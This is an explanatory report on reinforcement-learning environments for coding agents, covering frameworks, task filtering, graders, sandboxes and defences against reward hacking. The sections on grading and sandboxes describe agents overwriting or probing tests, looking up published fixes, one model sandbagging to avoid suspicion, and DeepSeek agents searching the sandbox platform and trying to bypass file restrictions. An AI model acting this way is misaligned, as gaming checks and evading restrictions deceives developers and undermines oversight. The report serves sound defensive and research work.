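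NeMo Gym runs each part as a separate web server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes four kinds: one for the agent, one for the model, one for the task's tools and grader, and one that decides the order of events. Because each server has its own software installation, an agent and a grader can use conflicting versions of the same library. An operator can also add capacity for slow test suites without changing the other servers.

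| System | Main parts | What users can swap | Where the grader sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | Client and environment server | Trainers and environments | In the environment; external rewards planned |
| verifiers v1 | Taskset, harness and runtime | Harnesses, and the place where the agent runs | In the taskset |
| NeMo Gym | Separate servers for agent, model, task resources and order of events | Agents, models, tasks and trainers | In the resources server, or in the task's own folder |

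The three systems can only partly use one another's environments. At its launch, verifiers v1 had unfinished support for OpenEnv and NeMo Gym. It fully supported Harbor, a simpler format that stores each task as a folder with its own tests, and NeMo Gym can run Harbor folders too. For now, an author who wants a task to work in many systems is probably best off writing it in Harbor's format.

### One repair task from start to finish

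SWE-smith is a collection of repair tasks that researchers at Stanford and Princeton made by putting bugs into working repositories and keeping the tests that caught them. A SWE-smith task in verifiers goes through four stages.

1. **Set-up.** The runtime starts a sandbox from the task's image. The repository contains the bug, but the tests that would expose it are missing.
2. **Attempt.** The agent works on the bug until it stops or reaches a limit. The software then saves its changes to the code in the trajectory.
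3. **Scoring.** The grader restores the missing tests from an earlier version of the repository, runs them and returns the reward. Keeping them out until now stops the agent from reading them.
4. **Clean-up.** The runtime deletes the sandbox.

Clean-up is easy to get wrong, because an agent that crashes may leave its sandbox running. In NeMo Gym's current design, the resources server owns the sandbox and deletes it after scoring, while the agent can use the sandbox but not destroy it. Some older NeMo Gym agents still run the whole episode themselves, so clean-up depends on them. DeepSeek's sandbox platform, DSec, uses an idle timer as a backstop. The sample code in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets this timer to 300 seconds.

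A failure during scoring can do more damage than a leftover sandbox. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that the environment returned a reward of zero whenever the scorer timed out, so a server failure counted as a bad painting. Suppose three of eight repair attempts succeed, but the grader times out on one of the successful ones. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1.29, so the update discourages a correct repair. Paniego changed the environment to return no score after a timeout and left those attempts out of the group. NeMo Gym has a similar marker that keeps such attempts out of the training data. Other maintainers could make this the default and lose little more than the discarded attempts.

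### 365,000 tasks behind one interface

In July 2026, Prime Intellect made 23 existing task collections available through the verifiers interface. *Scaling Agentic RL* reports that they contain roughly 365,000 tasks: about 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in the terminal and 137,600 in search. SWE-smith alone supplies 83,519 of them. The company kept each collection's original grading method but standardised how tasks are loaded, set up and cleaned up. For SWE-rebench V2, a set of tasks in 20 programming languages, this meant copying in about 3,600 lines of code just to read the output of different test programs.

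The release also includes about 135,000 ready-made images, which Prime Intellect stores next to its own sandboxes. Without such a store, a thousand simultaneous rollouts would quickly hit the download limits of Docker Hub, the usual public source. Large laboratories have the same problem; a single job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. When Huang and colleagues had every sandbox download its full image at the start, the work took 1.7 times as long as when sandboxes loaded data as needed. Prime Intellect's store is convenient for its customers, but it leaves much of this shared material dependent on one company's storage.

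The search tasks don't need such an image. They consist of questions and scoring, and the harness provides the search tool. This makes them easy to share, but they are hard to repeat exactly because search results change. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by having agents search a fixed set of 100,195 documents, but it accounts for only 830 of the 137,600 search tasks.

### What the quality test removes

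Many published tasks do not work. The image may fail to start, the tests may depend on a website that has changed, or the task may count as solved before the agent has done anything. Prime Intellect therefore checks that a software task's tests fail when nothing has been changed and pass once the reference fix is applied.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
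| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego, real-data part | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE, training set | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

These shares are a poor guide to how careful the original authors were. Most of the 56 tasks missing from R2E-Gym had tests that were sensitive to timing or the network. For SWE-rebench V2, the company dropped whole programming languages whose images were broken, so it may have removed some good tasks. Multi-SWE lost some tasks because the reference fix failed and others because the tests passed without any fix. Prime Intellect does not report how many tasks each problem removed.

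The headline total includes tasks that the company later filtered out of SWE-rebench V2, Multi-SWE and R2E-Gym. Without them, the total falls by about 28,000, to roughly 336,000. Some of the remaining collections have not yet gone through the full test. For TMax, a set of 14,600 terminal tasks, Prime Intellect reports only that every sandbox started and finished its set-up.

A task that no attempt can solve mostly wastes computing power, since GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts fail. A task that is already solved at the start can be worse, because it can teach the model to leave the code alone. If seven attempts change nothing important and pass, while one tries a real repair and breaks a test, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the failed repair −2.65.

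Unreliable tests are harder to remove. Prime Intellect repeated failed runs up to ten times to tell unreliable tasks from broken ones, then ran independent second passes. A reference fix that passes 80% of the time still has a 64% chance of passing twice in a row.

The two tests also cannot detect a grader that rejects correct work. Many tasks come from real code changes, and the original programmer's tests may require a specific error message or internal function name. An agent that fixes the bug differently will fail such tests, while the reference fix passes because the tests were written around it. Prime Intellect acknowledges this problem and is working on a way to have agents judge such attempts.

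Still, the tests catch a lot for what they cost. Prime Intellect publishes them as a single command that needs sandboxes but no model. A sandbox costs about 23 cents an hour at the commercial price in Microsoft Research's Orchard estimate. At that rate, checking all 4,703 Multi-SWE tasks once would cost about $360 if each of the two runs took ten minutes. Prime Intellect also keeps a public list of the tasks it removed, so others can check its decisions.

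### How agents build environments

Writing tasks by hand would be far too slow at this scale, so developers automate the work to varying degrees. SWE-rebench V2 collects recent code changes from GitHub. R2E-Gym also starts from real code changes but uses generated bug reports. Terminal-Lego, from Huawei and the University of Hong Kong, relies more on language models, which turn questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into about 13,800 tasks, each with instructions, tests and a reference solution. The pipeline keeps only the tasks that work when it runs them in a container.

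Running a task shows that its parts work together, but not that the task matches its source. If one model misreads a forum question and then writes the instructions, the solution and the tests, all three can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. To catch such mistakes, a second model or a person would have to compare a sample of the tasks with the original questions.

Alibaba's pipeline for its agent model ROME produced about 76,000 task instances. *Let It Flow* describes using ROCK, the company's sandbox manager, to generate trajectories and then check them for validity, security and safety. The security and safety checks go beyond Prime Intellect's tests, which only establish whether the reward is correct. A model can earn a reward legitimately and still run a command that no one would want it to learn.

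DeepSeek builds environments from reusable pieces. Huang and colleagues describe combining a base image with separately versioned layers for the task's files and for the tools. The developers can then update a tool without rebuilding every task that uses it. Tasks that need a complete operating system, such as Android, can start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's state.

Snapshots generally suit environments that are built automatically. An agent can install software until a project's tests run, and the pipeline can then save the machine, even if nobody could write down the steps. Snapshots are harder to review than build recipes, because a reviewer can read a recipe line by line but has to start a snapshot and search it to learn what it contains. Pipelines that save snapshots could reasonably keep a log of the commands that produced them.

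DSec also lets agents manage some of this infrastructure. An authorised agent can create projects and pass on part of its computing allowance, but it cannot grant permissions it does not hold. These limits matter more as agents take over building environments, because a mistake in a pipeline can use up thousands of sandboxes before anyone notices.

### Who governs the shared standard

Control of OpenEnv has moved twice since its launch. In June 2026, Hugging Face announced a committee of nine organisations, including Meta's PyTorch group, NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and the start-up Reflection. Microsoft and RadixArk joined later. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Hugging Face had contributed OpenEnv to it. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, also looks after the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Alibaba contributed its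 sandbox platform OpenSandbox the same day.

The foundation promises that no single company will control its projects, but two companies still do much of the day-to-day work on OpenEnv. According to Park's *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, four of the nine maintainers work for Reflection, three for Hugging Face, one for Meta and one for Microsoft. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA both sat on OpenEnv's committee, but verifiers remains Prime Intellect's project and NeMo Gym remains NVIDIA's.

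Park also reports that the foundation's technical committee approved OpenEnv on 6 October for "Growth", the middle of its three stages. In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, lists what a project needs to move up to that stage. Two unaffiliated organisations must use it in production, at least two must have contributed code over six months, and a committee member must accept a written plan for its growth. Surtani describes all three stages in terms of adoption, community and commitment. These criteria help users judge whether a project will last, but not whether its defaults are safe or its environments are good.

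The foundation also governs the standard but not the packages people write for it. A committee could still improve many packages at once by changing the templates and the checks that authors run before publishing. That would be easier now than later, since shortly before the move OpenEnv's documentation still described the project as experimental and likely to change.

### What a public hub checks, and what it could

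Hubs currently check mainly that a package is in the required format. Developers can run a validation command before uploading an OpenEnv environment to Hugging Face. According to OpenEnv, the command checks that the required files exist, that the package can run in a container and that a live server follows the agreed commands. An environment with a useless grader could pass all these checks.

Prime Intellect calls its Environments Hub a collection of "user-created tasksets". In the examples in *env push*, one command uploads a package and returns confirmation that it has been published, with no review in between. The careful validation in the July release therefore covers collections the company chose itself, and other packages on the hub may not have been through it.

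A hub could run the reference-fix and do-nothing tests on every upload and show the results beside the package. For search tasks, it could give the grader the stored answer, which should score 1, and a blank one, which should score 0. It could also require an exact image version and a short statement of where the tasks came from, what network access they need and whether grading happens in the agent's own sandbox. Scanning for malicious code would be a separate job. OpenEnv's planned automatic validation would go further by measuring how much an environment helps a model learn. That requires training runs, which would take far more compute than starting two sandboxes.

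Showing test results is probably a better first rule than refusing packages that fail. A strict rule would exclude some useful environments that have no reference solution. Authors can also avoid a hub, because anyone can install an environment directly from GitHub. Prime Intellect uses this method in its own instructions for the July release.

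## How attempts are graded and how agents cheat the grader

Training pushes a model towards whatever its grader rewards, so the model can learn from wrong grades as readily as from correct ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend.

### Kinds of grader and their two errors

Bug-repair tasks mostly use hidden tests, while mathematics problems and many search questions come with a stored answer. Nobody can write a test for whether a website looks good, so a second language model judges such results, usually against a list of criteria (a rubric). NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* also lists format checks, simulators and reward models. One training run can combine many graders. NVIDIA used 21 to train its Nemotron 3 Super model.

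A single task can also use both code and a model as graders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large agent models, describes office tasks with a rubric of yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and a model judges the open-ended ones. A model can give different verdicts on the same work, so Xiaomi's developers repeat the judgments with the same model and with others, and use disagreements to find ambiguous items.

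All these graders can reward a bad attempt (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). In the security benchmark CyberGym, for instance, the agent must write an input that triggers a known bug. The grader accepts an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. If the patch was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the grader rejects it. If the two versions also differ in unrelated ways, an input that triggers some other bug may pass. Xiaomi's developers replaced this check with one that compares the crash's error type and location in the code with those in the original crash report.

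To find errors in their coding graders, the developers have an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads all four attempts, decides which ones meet the specification and compares its verdicts with the grader's. The second agent can be wrong too, but the developers can use its disagreements with the grader to choose which tasks to check.

False negatives add noise because the model loses credit for correct work. False positives are more dangerous over a long run because each update reinforces the attempts that exploited them, so the model exploits them more often as training goes on. False negatives don't reinforce themselves this way.

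### How one cheat can take over a run

Suppose the policy attempts a hard bug eight times. Seven attempts fail without cheating, and the eighth passes by overwriting the tests. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. If two attempts had passed, each would get only +1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone success more strongly, and on a hard task that success may well be a cheat.

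Without the cheat, all eight attempts would have failed, and the group would have produced no training signal.

Large batches also make rare cheats more likely to turn up during training. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts. A trick that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts would turn up two or three times per step on average. Xiaomi's version of GRPO does reduce the extra weight given to rare successes, because it subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a lone success gets a weight of 0.875, while each of two successes gets 0.75. The lone success therefore gets 17% more weight, compared with 53% more if the algorithm also divided by the standard deviation.

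A cheat that the model never tries is never reinforced. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests models on a task in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes rewarded. When switching made up one in 23 decisions in the models' initial training text, nine of ten runs learned to switch. When it was rarer, reinforcement learning cut the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. Rare cheats can fade in the same way, unless a run samples them often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

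In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe how two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, learned to cheat on programming problems. The models could edit the tests but were not prompted to. In roughly the first ten training steps, they rewrote the tests in many attempts, but their solutions usually failed the new tests. They went back to solving the problems honestly for a while. From about step 25 they started rewriting the tests again, now replacing them with lines that only printed a message, and this soon dominated training. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

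The outcome depended on how much reward the models earned from honest work. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller model still returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Choosing tasks of moderate difficulty, as Alibaba did to save computing power, may therefore also reduce cheating.

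Once cheating has become the norm, the reward does little to reverse it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that the model almost stops changing when it cheats successfully on every attempt in a group. An honest solution would also earn a reward of 1, the same as the cheat.

Training can also strengthen things that merely accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For selection alone, the equation is

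$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ measures how much of a trait an individual has, $w$ is its number of offspring, and the bars mark averages over the population. The trait spreads if individuals that have it tend to leave more offspring. In training, attempts take the place of individuals, and those with a positive advantage become more probable.

Suppose that in the group above, the cheating attempt and one of the seven honest failures both deleted a log file. The covariance between deletion and advantage is (2.65 − 0.38)/8 = +0.28. Training therefore makes deletion more likely, even though deleting the file had no effect on the score. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on models trained with GRPO, and the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

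A flaw in a public environment reaches every team that trains on it, and each team's model can find the same trick independently. The trick can also spread through recorded attempts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open-weight coding agent from IQuest Research, warns that cheating can contaminate the data for supervised fine-tuning. A team that uses such data could train a model to imitate a trick without ever running the environment it came from.

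### Where public task sets leak

Some public task sets leave grading material where an agent can read it. Prime Intellect found the grading tests inside R2E-Gym's images, and both the tests and the grading scripts inside Multi-SWE's. The company considers this fine for the task sets' original evaluation software, but in its own training runs the agent works in the same sandbox as the grader.

The solution can also leak. A repository's version history may include the later change that fixed the bug. If whoever built the image compiled the project with the fix applied, build logs, compiled files and caches may contain traces of it. Some bug reports link to the discussion of the fix, and Prime Intellect removed such links from its version of SWE-rebench V2.

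The internet is a much larger source of leaked answers, because many of these tasks come from real bugs that someone has already fixed in public. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was asked to repair an import error in the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release that contained the fix and read its source code. In other cases, agents downloaded the corrected file, copied the latest version of the repository or read the public discussion of the bug. DeepSeek has also reported agents that looked for answers through the infrastructure around their sandboxes.

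It is debatable whether looking up a fix is cheating. Most employers would want a programmer to check whether a newer release already solves the problem. But in training, the model gets credit for a repair it did not work out, and looking up the fix won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

An agent can also learn about tests it cannot read. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Environments that score agents partway through an attempt are more exposed to this than those that score only the finished work.

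### Withholding the answers and separating the grader

Prime Intellect keeps the tests, expected outputs and grading scripts of its other collections out of the sandbox until scoring, as it does with SWE-smith. Before adding the hidden tests for SWE-Lego, the grader also restores any test file the agent has changed. These measures make cheating harder, but the grader still runs on a machine the agent could modify. An agent could, for example, alter the testing tool to always report success. The company has seen reward hacking in its own training runs and calls withholding the files "mitigation, not a guarantee".

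Its planned fix, still on the roadmap in July 2026, is to copy the agent's code changes into a separate, clean sandbox, add the tests and run them there. Anything else the agent had altered would not be copied.

Separate grading would not stop every cheat, because the tests still have to run the agent's code. In the training environment that Jose and Stastny built, one trick was to exit the program with a success code before the tests checked anything. Another was to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Both tricks are part of the submitted code, so they could work just as well in a clean sandbox. A grader can block early exits by running the agent's code in a separate process and counting a test as passed only if the test reports a result. Memorised outputs are harder to block, and the best defence is probably to use test inputs the agent has never seen.

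Wu and Tang provide the clearest before-and-after figures. They compared making the tests read-only with several ways of penalising cheating. In the table, the cheating rate is the share of attempts in which the trained model rewrote the tests when it had write access. They measured the solving rate separately, without that access.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
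|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable tests, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Writable tests, internal "shortcut" signal suppressed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Writable tests, penalty from a model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Writable tests, penalty based on the "shortcut" signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Read-only tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

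The "shortcut" signal is a pattern in the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang found it by comparing 60 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. The best penalty lowers the reward for attempts in which the signal is strong, before GRPO computes the advantages.

Making the tests read-only worked far better than any penalty, and the models also solved more problems without cheating. They rarely cheated even after regaining write access, probably because training had never rewarded cheating. The models are small and the loophole was deliberately obvious, so the exact rates won't carry over to large agents. Penalties remain useful for loopholes that developers haven't found.

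### Searching for flaws and auditing attempts

*MiMo-V2.6* describes several defences against cheating. The developers remove build logs, leftover patches, compiled project files and revealing caches from each environment. They cut the version history at the point where the agent starts and limit the agent's access to published fixes over the network. Before reinforcement learning, they train the model on examples in which it notices its own plan to cheat and returns to the task.

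A dedicated "hack agent" then tries to pass the tasks without solving them. It starts from tricks found in early experiments and looks for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen, and more after each round of repairs. The developers stopped when it could no longer cheat in any environment. This rule is strict, but it depends on the hack agent's skill, and the model in training may later find a trick the agent missed.

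The developers therefore keep auditing attempts during training. For many coding tasks, a grading agent compares all the attempts in a group and sets the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero before the software computes the advantages. Suppose two of eight attempts pass honestly and a third passes by cheating. Under standard GRPO, all three would get an advantage of +1.29. With the cheat's reward set to zero, the honest successes get +1.73 and the cheat gets −0.58. If the software instead set the cheat's advantage to zero after computing the advantages, the honest successes would stay at +1.29 and training would not discourage the cheat.

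Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both MiMo models. If that share applied to the whole batch, there could still be up to about 500 cheating attempts per step. The figure excludes cheats that the auditors missed, and because it comes from the final run with all the defences in place, it does not show how much any one defence helped.

The grading agent also deals with bad behaviour that falls short of cheating. Xiaomi's audits found that models trained without it wrote more code that suppressed errors, relaxed validation or changed settings to suit the evaluation. Such code may pass the tests despite being poor. The grading agent ranks the passing attempts by quality and moves advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Models trained this way tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

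*IQuest-Q1* adds checks while the agent works. Depending on the environment, the software blocks network access or intercepts a command before it runs, using rules based on cheating the developers have already seen. The agent gets a message that the operation is blocked and can continue by legitimate means. Afterwards, the developers use fixed rules and a model judge to review the commands, tool outputs and submitted solution. They exclude confirmed cheats from training and can send doubtful cases for further review. They don't report how much each type of check reduces cheating.

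Excluding a detected cheat from training teaches the model nothing, whereas setting its reward to zero makes the cheat less likely if other attempts in the group succeeded. Cheats that the auditor misses keep their full reward in both cases. Penalising only the detected ones therefore increases the advantage of undetected cheats, and may teach the model to cheat in ways that the auditor cannot recognise.

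Audits that rely on the model's written reasoning are especially vulnerable to this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution so that its score would not look suspicious. Auditors should therefore check which files the agent opened and what it changed, as well as its explanation.

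### Whether learned cheating spreads

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model that learns to cheat on code also behaves worse elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted at the available tricks. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached almost 100% within 24 training steps.

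They then gave the models tasks unrelated to the training problems. An automated auditor ran conversations based on 101 scenarios, and a judge scored them for deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour. In one of two further tests, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The overall misalignment score averages ten measures, and a higher score is worse.

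As models learned to cheat, their scores rose, ending between 0.25 and 0.36. Scores did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Some models were trained with inoculation prompting, where the prompt describes cheating as acceptable in this setting. They still cheated, but scored about as well as models that had never learned to. How the prompt describes cheating seems to matter at least as much as the cheating itself.

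Giving the model the same message in advance backfired. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every cheating model trained without the documents, so a developer who relied only on the models' stated opinions would have wrongly expected better scores.

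The experiment used only one base model, one environment and four or five runs per condition. Most real training tasks can also be solved honestly. The remedy is also in doubt, because Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts on the models they tested.

Højmark and colleagues studied a broader change, in which a model's behaviour comes to depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training, and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more the two copies differ in behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

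In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. A checkpoint from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader would reward finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader would reward honesty. For a checkpoint from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

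The same team also used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Sensitivity to the grader rose clearly on two of the four main evaluations, but the evidence was mixed on the other two. One of the mixed results came from real-world agentic programming exercises, the setting closest to bug repair, so that setting gives weaker support than the promise-breaking result.

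The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A model can apparently learn to cheat on tests without adapting much to a grader's other preferences.

*Physics of RL*, an online post built around a toy mathematical model, predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A likely reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. If real models behave like the toy one, the variety in large public collections of environments encourages reward-seeking as well as building general skill.

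Researchers are starting to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying how training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. If it proves practical, developers could use it to find out why cheating has increased before choosing a remedy.

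### What a framework can ship by default

Maintainers can adopt the easiest protections through their templates and examples. A template for coding tasks can keep the tests and the reference solution outside the sandbox, cut the version history at the starting point, and restore changed test files before scoring. These measures require almost no extra computing. The main work is converting existing environments, which Prime Intellect has already done for the software tasks in its July release. Network restrictions belong with these measures, but they can break tasks that install packages while the agent works.

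Grading each attempt in a separate, clean sandbox is a reasonable default for new coding environments. If copying the changes and starting the sandbox took two extra minutes per attempt, a step of 512 attempts would cost about $3.90 more at the commercial price of 23 cents an hour, or roughly $3,900 more over 1,000 steps. That is small compared with the cost of processors for a large run but substantial for a student, so maintainers should let users turn separate grading off. For some tasks, copying the code changes will not be enough, because the agent's work may include a running service or a configured machine.

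NeMo Gym has a marker for attempts whose scoring failed. A similar marker could exclude confirmed cheats, provided the framework applies it before computing advantages. When the cheat detector is unreliable, excluding these attempts is a safer default than setting their reward to zero.

Auditing every attempt with a model is too expensive to require of everyone. For the larger MiMo model, grading, which included quality rankings as well as cheat detection, took 12.7% of a $2.6 million reinforcement-learning budget, or about $330,000. Auditing a random sample costs less but can miss rare tricks. If agents cheat in one of every 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 250 attempts has only a 22% chance of including a cheat.

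A framework could start its audits with lone successes, meaning attempts that succeeded when every other attempt at the same task failed. These attempts get the largest advantages, so a cheat among them distorts training the most. With 64 tasks and eight attempts at each, at most 64 of the 512 attempts can be lone successes. The framework should also audit a small random sample, because a trick that has already spread will no longer show up as a lone success.

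It makes more sense for the publisher of an environment to run a hack agent's search than for each person who trains on it to do so. If the search used as many tokens as 16 ordinary attempts, it would cost about as much as generating one group of attempts for MiMo-V2.6. A public hub could pay for the search once per task and share the repairs with every user, though it would have to repeat the search as agents improve.

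Inoculation prompts take almost no work to add, but they are a poor default because the results on them conflict. Jose and Stastny note that they may also speed up cheating during training. A maintainer could offer them as a documented research option, with the cheating rate recorded alongside the reward.

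## Sandboxes and what agents have done inside them

During a training run, machines execute millions of commands that a half-trained model wrote and nobody reviewed. The sandbox limits what those commands can reach and damage. Developers can choose among several levels of isolation, and stronger ones generally take more memory and time.

### Four levels of isolation

The simplest option is to run the agent's commands as an ordinary process on the machine that runs the training software. The operating system keeps the process's memory separate from other programs, but the commands run with the same permissions as the account that started them, including its access to files and the network. If that account can delete a saved model or use a cloud password, the agent can too. This needs no set-up and adds almost no delay. It is reasonable when the model only answers questions, but not when it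 writes and runs code.

A container gives the commands their own file system, process list and network connection. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, use memory or send data. A kernel bug can let code escape its container or crash every container on the machine. Most developers use containers for bug repair because they start quickly and run ordinary Linux software.

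A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, code that takes over this kernel must still get past the software that simulates the hardware, which is much smaller than a kernel and offers fewer places to attack. Tasks in which the agent practises breaking into software need at least this level of isolation.

A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer. It isolates code about as well as a microVM does. Developers choose it mainly because it can run graphical programs and other operating systems, such as Android.

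DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, offers containers, microVMs and full virtual machines through one interface. It also has a lighter-weight option for short tasks, called FnCall, which runs tasks one after another in the same ready-made container. According to Huang and colleagues, the clean-up between tasks is "best-effort", so one task could leave traces for the next.

| DSec option | What separates the agent's code from the rest | Cost | Typical tasks |
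|---|---|---|---|
| FnCall | A container that successive tasks reuse | Lowest; no start-up for each task | Short programming problems |
| Container | Own files, processes and network, but a shared kernel | Low; DeepSeek has run 3,200 on one machine | Bug repair and general tool use |
| MicroVM | Own kernel | Higher; DeepSeek has run 800 on one machine | Security exercises and operating a computer |
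| Full virtual machine | Own complete operating system | Highest | Android and graphics |

### What stronger isolation costs

One unit of DSec has about 160 machines with about 250 terabytes of memory in total, or roughly 1.6 terabytes per machine. That is enough for 3,200 containers with half a gigabyte each, or 800 microVMs with two gigabytes each. The difference is not due to isolation alone, because the two kinds of sandbox run different tasks. Some of the difference is also avoidable, because when a microVM reads a file, both it and the host machine may keep a copy in memory. In a test by Huang and colleagues, letting the microVMs on a machine share one copy cut peak memory use by 40.2%.

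Developers can pack sandboxes this tightly because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of DSec's containers and microVMs use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. But crowding can distort rewards, because if a task has a time limit, the delay can make an attempt fail that would otherwise have succeeded. When other work took up half of a machine's capacity, a chess-playing agent took 45.2% longer over each step. DeepSeek's scheduling rules reduced the delay to 17.3%.

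The delay on each command also matters, because an agent issues many commands. Peng and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.28 seconds per command in Orchard, compared with 0.75 and 2.05 seconds in the commercial services E2B and Modal. The trajectories in their dataset average 47.5 turns, so at one command per turn the delays would total about 13, 36 and 97 seconds per trajectory. They attribute Orchard's speed to sending commands directly to the sandbox instead of through the cluster's central server. Routing commands efficiently may therefore save more time than weakening the sandbox's isolation would.

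### How DSec and ROCK keep untrusted code apart

On a typical day, one unit of DSec serves about 3 million sandboxes, with up to 380,000 running at once. It starts about 35 sandboxes a second on average but more than 5,000 a second at peak, because a training step needs all its sandboxes at about the same time. At this scale nobody can inspect each sandbox, so the platform has to enforce the rules automatically.

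DeepSeek's developers treat the servers that train the model as trusted and the sandboxes as untrusted. The two are on separate networks, and every request between them passes through a single gateway. Containers also run inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical machine.

Before DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent's harness ran alongside the training software. Since then it has run separately, in DSec. The developers made this change so that attempts would survive when another job took over the training processors. It probably also improves security, because gaining control of the harness no longer puts an agent on the machines that hold the model's weights.

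The training framework also sends a list of permitted network destinations with each task. In Huang and colleagues' example, the list allows downloads from Python's public package index but not from JavaScript's. A filter on each sandbox checks the address, port and protocol of outgoing traffic and rejects anything not on the list. The framework can change the list partway through a task, for instance to allow package downloads while the sandbox is being set up and block them before the agent starts.

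Alibaba's ROCK has a similar structure. A central controller decides where sandboxes run, and a worker on each machine starts them. A proxy called Rocklet applies the network rules and carries messages to the sandboxes. *Let It Flow* describes a second proxy that passes the agent's requests to the model. This proxy lets a harness inside the sandbox use the model without an open internet connection.

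ROCK is more useful than DSec to outside developers because they can run it on their own machines and use it with verl, OpenRLHF and other frameworks, whereas DeepSeek has published only some of DSec's storage code. However, DSec's isolation levels are described in more detail than ROCK's. ROCK can also put several agents in one sandbox, which is convenient for training them to work as a team, but nothing then stops one agent from altering another's files.

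### Answer-seeking and accidents in DSec

DeepSeek's agents have repeatedly used the sandbox platform itself to look for answers. They searched its files and logs, and tried to send it messages that looked like user requests. Some tried to replace a system program to get around checks. After the developers restricted access to the files, one agent looked for a way past the restriction. The attempt damaged the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

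Other agents searched the network for package servers they could reach, then used them to get code that already did what the task asked. Huang and colleagues give no rates, so it is unclear whether these were rare events among millions of sandboxes or a regular problem.

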